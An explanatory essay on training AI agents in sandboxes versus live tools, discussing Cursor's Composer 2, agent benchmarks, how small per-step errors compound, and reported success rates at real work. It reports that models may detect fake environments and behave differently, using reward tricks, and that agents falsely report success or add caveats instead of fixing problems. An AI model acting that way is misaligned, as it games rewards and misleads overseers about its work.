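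A learned skill can remain useful when the content a tool returns changes. If a ferry timetable changes, an agent can still use its note that dates begin with the day, but not its note that the last ferry leaves at 22:00. Agents that keep notes therefore need to separate how a tool works from what it returned on a particular day.

Many failures would also remain even if models knew their tools better. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) contains 1,000 human-written tasks for 36 real servers with 220 tools. In its automated diagnosis, 63.3% of failures came from problems such as misunderstanding the task, combining results badly or stopping at the wrong time. The rest came from errors in the tool calls.

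### Bringing the sandbox closer to the product

Developers have good reasons to avoid live services in training and testing. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) runs 141 servers locally because unstable remote servers make results hard to reproduce. *PhGPO* (2026) has a language model generate every tool response during training. This avoids side effects and outages, but the generated responses may not reflect the real tools' odd rules.

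Cursor made the training environment for Composer 2 as similar to its product as it could. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took the open model Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The model trained in the same harness as the product, meaning the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Each attempt had its own virtual computer with a full development environment. Some tools rely on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a separate copy of those servers for training. A filter on internet traffic limited the effects on outside systems.

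Cursor deliberately made the training copy differ from the product in a few places. It made some tools stricter about their inputs, to encourage precise calls, and removed others. It also watched for unwanted habits and added rewards to correct them. At one point, for example, the model began to use only the terminal.

Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, but its description is much shorter than theirs. In one task, a user reports that a program announced a failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The cause is a bug in a separate build tool, and to find it the agent has to connect the code with server logs that contain unrelated warnings.

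Composer 2 did much better than its predecessor and the model it started from. These are the scores in Cursor's harness:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The gain over Kimi K2.5 was largest on CursorBench, the benchmark most like the training. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix real bugs in several programming languages, Kimi's developers reported that K2.5 scored 73.0% in their own harness, almost the same as Composer 2. Training in the product's harness makes sense because users will have the same one, but the model may perform less well in others. The extra training on code also contributed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a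 realistic sandbox.

CursorBench still isn't live use. Its tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who may work differently from its customers, and nobody is waiting for the result. Cursor has a separate test of how the model responds when a user interrupts it or gives feedback partway through a task. This matters because an agent that has only practised fixed requests may treat a change of mind as a distraction. (The later training on real users' responses addresses this gap more directly.)

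Tool skills learned in a sandbox may not carry over to real use, even if the sandbox is a close copy. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that models can sometimes tell whether an environment is fake. He said they then show "different behaviors during RL than in production", including tricks to raise the reward. He gave no figures or examples, so his remark doesn't establish how often this happens. If he is right, a model could learn one set of habits for the sandbox and another for real use, and a test in the same sandbox would measure only the first.

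In the same interview, Cassano said that some tools are hard to describe briefly and that training can teach the model the best way to use them. This suits Cursor because it controls both the model and the tools, so it can retrain the model when it changes the tools. A travel company doesn't control the ferry service, so it has more reason to keep what its agent learns in notes that staff can correct.

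### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can still fail often. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 99%, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

A small difference between the sandbox and the live service can greatly reduce how many multi-step tasks an agent completes. If live conditions reduce success at each step from 99% to 95%, an agent that completed 82% of its 20-step tasks in the sandbox will complete only 36% in live use.

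The calculation assumes that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. If the agent corrects a share r of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting error at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 90%, that chance is 0.1%, and success over 20 steps rises to 98%. If the agent corrects half of its mistakes, success over 20 steps is about 90%.

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can detect the mistake and the action can still be reversed. A rejected date format meets both conditions. But the agent could not detect that the Shanghai trains were missing, and a cancelled ticket can't be rebooked if the ferry is full. The agent must also change course when it finds a problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that, in two case studies, agents did not backtrack effectively during six days of work. When their own automated reviews identified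 problems, they added caveats to their findings instead of trying a new approach.

Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose an agent misreads the date format in 1% of tasks and gets all 20 steps wrong in those tasks, but makes no mistakes in the others. Its accuracy at each step is 99%, and it completes 99% of tasks. With the same accuracy but independent errors, it would complete about 82%.

The live-server results suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. The strongest models that Kamiński and colleagues tested scored 7 to 8 points higher on a single attempt than when they had to succeed on all three. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded all three times on 51% of tasks, which puts its single-attempt score at about 59%. If every task had a 59% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 20% of tasks, so it must have solved some tasks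 reliably and failed others repeatedly. The recordings may exaggerate this, because a model that consistently takes a valid but unrecorded route will fail every time. But where the failures are real, running the agent again won't help much unless it finds out what it has misunderstood.

### What success rates at work can show

Some companies now publish figures for agents doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

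Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. When an agent falsely reports success in a sandbox, the only result may be a wrong reward, but at work someone may build on the mistake.

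Real work also seems to be harder than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. After an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, the estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert who knows a company's systems may finish a job much faster than the skilled outsiders whose times benchmarks often use. The rest fits other evidence that clean practice tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult.

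None of these figures shows whether sandbox exploration helped or hurt. OpenAI's agents differ in many ways from those it used in March, and the company did not compare versions with and without a particular kind of practice. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers may also have changed what they ask agents to do. For example, if agents complete 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from half to three-quarters would raise overall success from 50% to 65% without any improvement in the agents.

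The differences between kinds of work are just as hard to interpret. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading information and noticing problems. Code that runs models for users has to fit a large existing system and may fail only under heavy use. The 25% success rate could be due to unfamiliar tools, difficult programming, or stricter standards.

No published study appears to have tested agents trained by exploring tools against otherwise similar agents in real product use. Lv and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used a small model and simulated tools. A better test would train two copies of one model, one through exploration and the other by another method at the same cost, then randomly assign real tasks to them. It would need to count harmful actions and false reports of success as well as completed tasks. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting a five-point difference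 from a 46% success rate would take about 1,600 tasks per version, which a large company could collect quickly.
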